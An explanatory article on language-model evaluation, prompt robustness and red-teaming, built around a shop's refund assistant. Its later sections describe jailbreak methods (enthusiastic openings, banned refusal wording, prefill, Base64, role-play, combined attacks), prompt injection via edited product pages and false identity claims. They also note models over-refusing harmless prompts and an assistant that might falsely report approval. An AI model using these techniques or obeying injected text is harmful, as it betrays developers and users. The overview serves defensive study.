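# Adversarial Prompts and Red-Teaming as Tests of Language-Model Evaluations

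## What are prompts, evaluations and red-teaming?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and customer-service assistants on such models, and before releasing one they usually want a score for how well it works. An evaluation produces that score using a set of inputs, a way of running the model on them and a rule for grading the answers. Red-teaming is a harsher test in which people or other programs make an organised attempt to make the system fail, so that its owners learn where it is weak. Evaluators and attackers both reach the model mostly through its prompt.

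### Prompts and the answers they produce

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers, and what the user types is often the smallest part of it. For example, an online shop might use an assistant to handle refund requests. The shop's developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which set out how long customers have to return goods and how large a refund the assistant may issue without staff approval. A customer then writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. Software adds the order record and perhaps an earlier email, and the model receives all of this as one long text.

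NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a system prompt as instructions that typically come before other input and that may, but need not, carry more trust. NIST also points out that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, so nothing strictly separates the shop's rules from the contents of a customer's email.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it generates text partly at random. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. An early draw can affect much of the answer that follows. For example, if a customer asks for a refund and the reply begins with "Unfortunately",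 it will probably not grant one.

The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has the score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" are in play, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 84 to 16, and at temperature 2 it flattens to about 60 to 40.

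At temperature 0 the software always picks the top token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services still return varying answers at that setting. The main cause, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes from the post, is the changing load on the servers. A service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error is enough to change which one ranks first. The kettle customer could in principle get one answer on a quiet morning and another during a sale.

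### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose the shop wants to know how good its assistant is. Staff pick 200 ordinary requests from past correspondence and write down the correct decision for each under the refund policy. They run the assistant once on every request and compare its decisions with their own. It gets 184 right, or 92%.

Nearly any evaluation has inputs, a run, a judge and some way of aggregating the verdicts, though the names for these parts vary. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls an input with its success criteria a task, each attempt at it a trial, and the logic that scores the attempt a grader. The harness is the software that runs everything and adds up the results. An evaluation tests the model together with its system prompt and the surrounding software, since a change to any of these could change the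 score.

Changing the test can also change the score, even if the assistant stays the same. For example, Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is sensible advice for finding faults, but a shop that followed it would be testing the kind of request its assistant had already got wrong, and would probably see a score well below 92%.

Running each request only once also doesn't show whether the same requests would fail again. The assistant might always get the same 184 requests right and the other 16 wrong, or it might have a 92% chance of success on each request, so that a different 16 or so would fail on another run. Running the set three times would help distinguish these cases. The assistant would get 92% of the requests right on all three attempts in the first case, but only about 78% (0.92³) in the second. Anthropic considers this stricter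 count especially important for customer-facing systems, whose users expect reliable behaviour every time.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Simple programs are fast and consistent, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Models handle free text better, but someone has to check their verdicts against those of people, who are slow and expensive. A judge that reads only the conversation will pass an assistant that says it has issued a refund, even if the payment system has no record of one. Even a careful scoring rule can miss a case. Anthropic says its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

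The shop then combines the results into a percentage that treats all errors alike. A wrongly refused $15 refund and a wrongly paid $900 one each lower the assistant's score by half a percentage point. The shop might prefer a score that weights errors by the money involved.

Whether the 92% can be described as "handles refund requests correctly" depends on the test's validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. Validity is partly a matter of coverage. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, borrows the concept of content validity from the theory of educational and psychological testing, which requires a test's items to represent the whole domain that the score is about. An exam with only arithmetic on it is a poor test of mathematics, however carefully someone marks it. The shop's 200 requests came from ordinary customers with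 ordinary problems, in the customers' own words.

### Rewording, misleading content and malicious instructions

Future customers will type messages other than those 200, and their messages can differ from the tested ones in ways that need separate treatment.

Innocent rewording changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. For example, the customer might write in a hurry, misspell "kettle", or set the complaint out as a numbered list. The correct decision stays the same, so if the assistant's decision changes, and repeated runs rule out sampling noise, the assistant got at least one version wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab formally defines a model as robust at an input x if it responds correctly to every variant x′ that lies within a set distance of x and has the same meaning. This standard is demanding because a model fails it by responding incorrectly to just one variant among thousands.

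Misleading content is false or irrelevant information in a prompt that doesn't tell the assistant to do anything. For example, a customer might give the wrong delivery date or say that someone on the phone promised an extension. The customer may be lying or misremembering, and the text looks the same either way. The right response depends on what the assistant can check. It can check the date against the order record, but the prompt may contain nothing that shows whether the extension was promised.

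A malicious instruction tells the model to do something its rules forbid, such as approving a refund that the policy excludes. Stanford AIMS Lab puts embedded instructions and paraphrases under the same definition, as variations on an input. The definition fits embedded instructions badly, because adding a command changes a message's meaning and not just its wording. The model should handle the genuine request, if there is one, and ignore the command.

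These categories classify prompts by their text and don't cover the writer's intent. An adversarial prompt is any prompt that someone chooses or alters to make the model fail, and it need not contain a command. For example, an attacker could try hundreds of harmless-looking paraphrases until one happened to make the model issue a refund.

Malicious instructions also differ in who plants them. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do what its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an attachment, and the model follows them as if the shop or the customer had given them. NIST uses the term more broadly. It calls the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection and also has a "direct" kind, in which users try to override the system prompt. The narrower meaning makes it clearer who is harmed. A customer who jailbreaks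 the refund assistant takes money from the shop, whereas a stranger's hidden text may make the assistant act against the customer's interests.

### Where red-teaming came from

Red-teaming began as a military exercise. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to US simulations in the 1960s meant to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. The practice then spread to computer security, where companies hire specialists to break into their networks and report how they got in, so that the companies can close the gaps. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, follows the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in defining AI red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. According to *STAR*, red-teaming differs from ordinary use because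 it is intended to bring out undesirable behaviour. It is thus one kind of stress test, an evaluation under deliberately hostile or difficult conditions.

A red team has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. It describes that attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources in a threat model. NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making it produce wrong output, extracting private information and getting around restrictions on its use. Some attackers can only send the model messages, while others can alter documents it will read, tamper with its training data or change the model itself. Their knowledge of the model ranges from almost nothing to full access to its internals.

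One plausible attacker of the refund assistant is a customer who wants a refund on a coat they wore all winter. This customer has a chat window and a few hours to try, but has never seen the system prompt. Another plausible attacker is an outside seller who can edit a product page that the assistant consults. A red team that plays only the customer will not test attacks made through the product page.

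Before 2022, researchers had already paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies, and one public dataset held about 5,000 such conversations. Two papers published that year were among the first large red-teaming studies of language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind automated this work. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text judged the replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the half a million questions, or 3.7%.

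The researchers then trained the question-writing model to provoke offence, and one version succeeded more than 40% of the time against the same chatbot. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in some form of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The model had learned to exploit one weak spot repeatedly. The chatbot's failure rate depends on who or what is asking the questions, so neither 3.7% nor 40% is an absolute measure of it.

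In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on models built by Anthropic. The workers had loose instructions to hold a conversation with the assistant and get it to behave badly. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on those workers' habits.

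The study compared models of three sizes, each in a plain version and three versions with different safety measures. Models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The models that were hardest to attack tended to stay harmless by being evasive, which is a limited success for an assistant.

One of the safety measures was a prompt containing 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt had been effective in the group's earlier evaluations, which used fixed inputs. But when the crowdworkers attacked the models, those with the prompt were not significantly harder to break than those without it. The two tests also scored harm differently, so the attacks may not explain the whole discrepancy. Still, anyone who had seen only the earlier results would have trusted the prompt too much.

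The refund assistant has so far faced only a fixed test, in which it decided 184 of 200 requests correctly, or 92%. If those requests are a random sample of ordinary ones, the true rate is between about 87% and 95%, with 95% confidence. But this margin accounts only for chance in which ordinary requests the staff picked. It would be just as narrow if one misspelt word or one hidden sentence could make the assistant break the shop's policy. To learn more, the shop could commission a red-team test and look at its attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as reached. It could also collect diagnostic signals, measurements that show what is wrong with a prompt and so how to rewrite it. How much can we infer from the 92% score about how the assistant behaves when people reword their requests, mislead it or attack it?

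## How much do reworded or misleading prompts lower accuracy?

The shop's staff can begin to measure this by rewriting all 200 requests in their test in ten styles, such as hurried typing with misspellings, a numbered list and a long polite letter, while keeping the correct decisions the same. Suppose the assistant gets 88% right on average over the ten styles and 74% in the worst one. Each failure is a wrong decision on a legitimate request, because the test leaves out requests to break the shop's policy, which are a separate problem.

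### The size of a drop

Researchers call a controlled change to a prompt a perturbation. They often express its effect as a performance drop rate:

performance drop rate = 1 − (score under perturbation / clean score)

The clean score is the score on the original wording. The assistant's drop rate is 1 − 88/92 = 4.3% on average and 1 − 74/92 = 19.6% in the worst style. A negative rate means the change improved the score.

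Dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean score helps compare models that start from different levels, but it can make a change look small. When the assistant's accuracy falls from 92% to 88%, its error rate rises from 8% to 12%, a 50% increase. Multiple-choice tests also limit the drop, since a model that guesses at random among four options still gets about 25%.

The average estimates how many decisions will be wrong if future customers use the ten styles about equally often. The worst style matters more if a particular group uses it, such as people who dictate their messages or write in a second language, because accuracy for that group would normally be 74%.

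Neither figure gives the share of requests that the assistant gets right in all ten styles. An average of 88% over ten styles means 240 wrong decisions out of 2,000. If the errors fall on the same requests, up to 74% of requests could be right in every style. If they are spread out, the assistant could get each of the 200 requests wrong at least once, leaving none right in every style. This matters to the shop because customers can rephrase and try again after a wrong answer or a right one they don't like.

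The lowest of ten scores will also look bad partly by chance. If the assistant's true rate were 88% in every style and its errors were independent, the lowest score would still be around 84% or 85%. A score of 74% is too low for chance to explain, but a "worst wording" of 85% would give the shop very little evidence that wording affects accuracy.

### Early results

The drop rate comes from *PromptRobust* (2023), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, which tested models that are now several generations old. The researchers altered the instruction that accompanies every question in a test and left the questions alone. Character-level changes introduced typos, word-level changes substituted synonyms or words that fit the context, and sentence-level changes added irrelevant statements or random strings to the end. For meaning-level changes, the researchers wrote instructions in six other languages and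 translated them into English, which gave unusual phrasing with roughly the same sense. Software searched for the typos and substitutions that lowered accuracy the most, so these were adversarial prompts and not a sample of what users type.

Over 13 datasets, the two word-level methods lowered scores by 31% and 33% on average. (The paper's introduction gives 39%, which doesn't match its results.) Translated instructions lowered them by 22%, typos by 17% to 21%, and added sentences by 11% to 12%. The drop varied much more by model than by method. Scores fell by 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, but by 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4's test was easier, though. Running the search against it was too expensive, so the researchers reused prompts optimised against ChatGPT.

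Other work found similar swings in accuracy with prompts that weren't written as attacks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt, 45 points lower than with its best.

### Wrong answers or bad marking?

A swing that large is a reason to suspect the scoring. If the shop's scoring program looks for the word "approved" and the assistant writes that the customer will have the money back by Friday, the program counts an error even though the decision is right. A new prompt template that makes the assistant wordier would then lower its score without changing its decisions.

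Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates, and scored the results by two methods. The older method either searches the output for an answer in a fixed format or takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another language model judged whether each written answer matched the reference, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Model rankings also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

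A language model isn't always necessary to fix the problem. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognises equivalent expressions produced scores about as stable as the model judge's. Human annotators largely agreed with the model judge on a sample of answers, although such judges also make errors.

This convincingly explains much of the older evidence on templates. It may also explain some of the drops in *PromptRobust*, since a search that keeps any wording that lowers the score will also keep wordings that only disrupt the answer format. But the experiment changed only the instructions and the way of asking for an answer, so it didn't test the effects of typos in the questions, distractions or false information.

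Even when average scores are stable across templates, answers to individual questions can change. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the grade was the same under every template, including questions the model always got wrong. The figure was 88% for short factual questions but only 52% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is reasonable if the aim is to rank models by average score. But the other 27% of questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Each sample came from a single model, either Gemma 2 or GPT-4.1 mini, so current models might do better.

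### Typos and paraphrases in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of rewording on the same tests, which makes it easier to see what has improved. The study tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on altered versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. An automated check, backed by human annotators for the riskiest changes, found that 99.8% of the sampled questions still contained everything needed to answer them. The losses below are in percentage points, for the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

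| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typos, odd spacing, split or merged words | 9.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 21.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 14.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Paraphrases | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.4 |

Stray punctuation around the prompt badly disrupts Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, but barely affects the two commercial models. Changes within words, however, lower GPT-5's accuracy as much as Llama's. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. But when the researchers had Claude reason step by step, its average loss from the worst word-level changes only fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

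The low figures for paraphrases call for some caution because a language model wrote the paraphrases. It may have put the questions into tidier language that other models can process easily, which real customers won't do.

The study also separates hard questions from unstable ones. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of the wordings, the variance of its results on that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and largest when it is right half the time. The average of this variance over all questions is the part of the total variance that comes from wording. The rest comes from differences in difficulty between questions. If the refund assistant always failed the same 12% of requests, none of the variance would come from wording, but all of it would if the assistant failed every request in 12% of styles. Romanou and colleagues found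 that wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each test ran only once, and some answers would have changed on a second run with the same wording.

Typos still lower the accuracy of a later model, GPT-5.4. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with its keyboard neighbour in 10% of the words in each question. GPT-5.4's average over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, a relative drop of 10%. With extended reasoning, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, a relative drop of 16%. The test used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two modes may be partly chance, but extended reasoning clearly didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

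The researchers attribute the effect of misspellings to how models split words into tokens. A common word usually becomes one or two familiar tokens, but a misspelling breaks it into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. In smaller open models, whose internal workings the researchers could inspect, these fragments also drew attention away from the rest of the question. Adding "um" or "you know" lengthened the prompt without breaking up any words, and it hardly changed those models' accuracy.

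Some of the lost accuracy comes from a flaw in the test. A program that swaps characters can turn $15 into $51, which makes the original answer wrong. On arithmetic problems that the open models had previously solved, swaps that changed a number led to an error 77% of the time, against 33% for other swaps. A fair robustness test would leave numbers unchanged. But changed numbers can't explain all of the loss, since GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode also lost 19 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage, few of which should depend on a digit.

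### Irrelevant additions

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant text that would make models fail at math problems when added to the prompt. Their method, CatAttack, had one model repeatedly rewrite problems until DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, got them wrong. It succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the rewritten versions also led to wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model trained to reason step by step. When people checked those versions, only 60% still had the same meaning as the original.

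The researchers then extracted three additions that could go with any problem: general advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They tried these on 225 problems. The paper's headline figure is an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer, but DeepSeek R1's error rate only tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%. That is a performance drop rate of 3%.

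Even this may overstate the effect, because the 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three additions caused an error. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on a single attempt, three attempts with no additions would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. Separately, the suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice raised it by 70%, and the cat fact left it unchanged. The additions also made R1's answers more than twice as long in 16% of cases, which costs the operator money even when the answer is right.

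Newer models mostly cope with irrelevant text, at least on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average score by at most half a point. GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.1 points with reasoning off and changed by at most 0.6 points with it on. But as the paper's subtitle indicates, these averages hide changes in individual answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The shop's overall score could therefore stay the same while different customers get the wrong decision.

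Distractions lower accuracy more when they resemble the material the model has to use. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 unnecessary rules to logic puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy hardly changed (99.7% to 98.8%), but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.9% to 76.6%. Adding 600 tokens of obvious filler had little effect, so prompt length wasn't the main cause. In a similar test of open-weight models, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that most coped with 32 irrelevant rules. At least three made no errors even with 128, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Neither size nor training in reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

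A paragraph about the weather therefore probably won't lower the refund assistant's accuracy, but pasting the rules for returning furniture above the rules for returning kettles might.

### False information from the user

The largest drops in accuracy in recent tests come from users who say things that aren't true. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five leading models as doctors questioning a patient played by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The patient had one of 85 conditions and behaved in one of 17 ways. It cooperated fully in one version, was difficult in a single respect in ten, and combined two kinds of difficulty in six. Each of the 7,225 dialogues ended in a diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses, and the worst case is the lowest score under any of the 16 uncooperative versions.

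| Model | Cooperative patient | Withholds facts | Invents symptoms | Worst case | Worst drop in points | Worst drop rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 36.5 | 54.1 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 63.5 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 29.4 | 48.2 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 45.9 | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 63.5 | 49.4 | 30.6 | 38.8 | 56% |

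Gemini loses the most points in the worst case and Qwen the fewest, but Gemini also starts with the highest accuracy. Their drop rates are close, at 60% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.

Invented symptoms lowered every model's accuracy more than withheld facts did, by an average of 22 points compared with 10. Patients who invented symptoms still disclosed nearly as many true facts as cooperative ones, so the models weren't short of information. Asking more questions can recover a withheld fact but doesn't remove a false one. Vague or incoherent patients caused no significant loss, and Claude even scored somewhat higher with them, so the models could handle poor expression as long as the facts came through.

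All five worst cases combined invented symptoms with a second difficulty. In one case, the patient had a harmless inner-ear disorder that causes brief dizziness when the head moves. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only withheld facts or only gave false ones. When the patient did both, hiding the short duration and the link to head movement and giving false details in their place, four of the five models diagnosed a temporary loss of blood flow to the brain. Across all cases, accuracy under this combination averaged 40%, compared with about 49% if the two behaviours had acted independently.

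It's unclear how much of this loss a good doctor would have avoided, because the study didn't give human doctors the same patients. The models also couldn't order blood tests or examine anyone, and four of the five ran without extended reasoning. But some failures were avoidable. One patient had a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug but described symptoms of meningitis. Claude asked what medication the patient was taking and got the diagnosis right, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked. In other cases, the dialogue may not have contained enough information to expose the false story. The refund assistant is in the same position when a customer claims an extension that the shop has no record of.

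Later models also have this problem. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) introduced misleading messages into long conversations about scientific problems. One kind of message lowered Claude Opus 5's accuracy by between 2 and 61 points, depending on the comparison. Because the effect varied so much, an average over all the comparisons would be of little use to anyone with a particular application in mind.

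### Uneven progress

Language models have become much less sensitive to layout and plainly irrelevant text since 2023, but typos and false information still lower their accuracy substantially. The exact change is hard to determine because the early studies searched for instructions that lowered accuracy, while most later ones applied fixed changes to questions.

Even the best models differ in how much altered prompts affect them. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs would do, then altered the programs or their inputs. Gemini 3 Pro's result was practically unchanged, while GPT-5.2 fell by 19.5 on the paper's robustness measure. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 text changes to competition mathematics problems. Leading models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused to answer many of the altered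 prompts. Some open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Refusals of harmless problems and mistakes in algebra both lower the score, but they need different fixes.

Training can even remove robustness that other models with the same base architecture have. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models, including some that shared a base architecture. One of these was trained to copy a stronger model's outputs, with no further stage of corrections to its own. It scored 2.6 out of 100 on altered language-understanding questions, while a counterpart scored 56.9. The shop should therefore rerun its ten reworded versions whenever it changes the underlying model, even if the new one does better on the original 200 requests.

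## Why do malicious prompts make a model break its rules?

A rule in a language model's prompt only makes some replies more likely than others. The rest of the prompt also affects those likelihoods, so an attacker looks for text that outweighs the rule. For example, a shop might put its return policy in its assistant's system prompt. The assistant normally follows the policy, so a customer who plainly asks for a refund on a coat they wore all winter probably won't get one, but a different wording might work. In ordinary software, a programmer could block late refunds with a line of code, whatever the customer wrote.

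Other rules come from the company that trains the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The company then trains it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse harmful ones. A malicious prompt can weaken those refusals, lead the model to state falsehoods, or make it disobey the developer who wrote the system prompt.

### Helpfulness and safety in conflict

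Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced many jailbreaks to competing objectives, a conflict between the aims of a model's training stages. Training rewards a model for following harmless instructions and continuing text naturally, as well as for refusing harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the first two aims. It may, for example, tell the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model follows it, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after an enthusiastic opening.

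The researchers tested this on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. GPT-4 answered one of them when asked directly, two when the prompt demanded a neutral greeting as the opening, and seven when it demanded an enthusiastic opening. With so few requests, the difference between two and seven could be partly chance. A second attack banned the usual wording of refusals, and GPT-4 answered eight requests. When the researchers reversed those rules to encourage apologies and caveats, it answered none. This is better evidence because the two prompts were similar in length and form and differed mainly in whether they discouraged refusal.

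Newer evidence comes from prefill, a feature of some services that lets a programmer write the first words of the model's reply, for example to fix the format of an answer. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested it on an open-weight Chinese model for FAR.AI, a research organisation. Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers started its answer with the same short text each time. Since the researchers wrote the opening themselves instead of instructing the model to write it, most of the effect must come from the model's tendency to continue existing text.

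Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't remove the conflict. They pointed to the training method of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which in simplified form maximises

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

The reward is high for answers that people prefer, including proper refusals. The other two terms, weighted by β and γ, keep the model close to what it learned before. When a refusal would be a very unnatural continuation, these terms oppose the reward, whatever the model's size. This is a good argument that some conflict will remain under this kind of training, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. A developer can give refusals more weight, at the risk of over-refusal, where the model also rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

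A company that runs its own model can also stop customers from writing the start of a reply, but it cannot stop people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

### Safety training that doesn't cover unusual input

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When requests and answers were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded text.

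Greater ability thus created a new weakness, but it also helped against some other attacks. A popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. It never succeeded with Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. This training also led Claude to refuse a harmless request in the same format, and it did not prevent some other attacks. For both Claude and GPT-4, at least one of the 28 attacks in the comparison worked on each of the 32 requests.

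Combining techniques worked better than using them one at a time. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and it did about as well on 317 requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same explanation to attacks that a model resists individually but not in combination. Safety training may cover each technique but not their combinations, because there are far too many to train on each one.

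The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the safety training of commercial models, so they inferred gaps in it by seeing which attacks worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two mechanisms as a prominent hypothesis and the exact reasons for many failures as poorly understood. A single attack can also use both mechanisms, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes.

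Developers respond by adding classifiers, separate programs that check the request or the answer and block it if it looks harmful. A classifier doesn't have to help the user, so it avoids the conflict between helpfulness and safety. However, Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter can't recognise a harmful request written in an encoding it can't decode. They concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

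Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining, one of five practices in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 overview from the research institute GovAI. If a model never learned how to make a weapon, an attacker gains less by getting past its refusals. This doesn't help the shop, because its assistant has to know how to issue refunds.

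### Instructions hidden in data

An outside seller who can edit a product page can hide an instruction there without ever talking to the assistant, which reads the instruction when a customer asks about the product. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model has no such separation and treats all text the same way. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this as the structural cause of prompt injection.

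Prompt injection mainly weakens a model's obedience to the developer and the user, but it can also weaken truthfulness and confidentiality. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that people can trick AI systems into giving biased answers or disclosing business secrets and personal data. A shop's AI assistant, for example, might praise a poor product to a customer who doesn't know that the seller wrote part of the assistant's prompt.

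The main response is to train models to follow an order of priority called an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following because a hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when two sources conflict. If the system prompt forbids refunds after 30 days and the customer writes "ignore the 30 days", the model should follow the system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* therefore also counts jailbreaks as failures of the hierarchy when they lead to behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.

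Companies rank instructions differently. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI puts its own root rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages and users, and by default gives no authority to the output of tools, such as a page the model has fetched. Anthropic states that its order for Claude is not strict. Some flexibility is useful, because a customer may legitimately ask the assistant to follow the return steps on a manufacturer's page. The software around the model must also mark where each text came from. If it placed the seller's page among the developer's instructions, even a model that followed the order perfectly would do what the seller wanted.

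The first attempt to train such a priority order, in 2024, taught GPT-3.5 three levels using invented conflicts between them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* extends this to five levels and treats violations of the highest ones as the most serious. But training only makes a model less likely to obey the wrong source, and instructions and data still reach it through the same channel. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can still give too much internal weight to a user's request when it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Because models learn the hierarchy through training, unusual input could weaken it the same way it weakens refusals.

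A shop that rents its model usually can't retrain it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reviews some simpler defences. Special markers can show the model where data begins and ends, but they may not work if the model hasn't been trained to understand them. Repeating the system prompt after the customer's message helps modestly, but doesn't address instructions hidden in documents.

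The lack of a firm boundary makes prompt injection possible, but models that share this weakness vary widely in how well they resist it. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, ran the same prompt-injection tests on four models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 59. The gap presumably comes mostly from training. A perfect score on a published test doesn't mean injection is impossible, so the shop would be wise to also enforce its refund limit in the payment software, where no prompt can change it.

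### False context about who is asking and why

Whether an answer is acceptable can depend on who will use it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a test with 542 biology prompts sorted into three levels of risk. SecureBio holds that models should restrict the most dangerous topics for everyone, open the middle level to verified researchers, and answer ordinary biology questions for anyone. But a model that sees only text can't tell a verified researcher from someone who claims to be one.

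An attacker can exploit this by giving a false identity or purpose. This overlaps with competing objectives, since claiming that a request is for education or research makes helping look more appropriate. It also resembles the way false symptoms misled models acting as doctors. In both cases, the model relies on a statement it cannot check. If the shop's customer says that a manager approved the late refund, the assistant may grant it and then falsely tell the next member of staff that it was approved.

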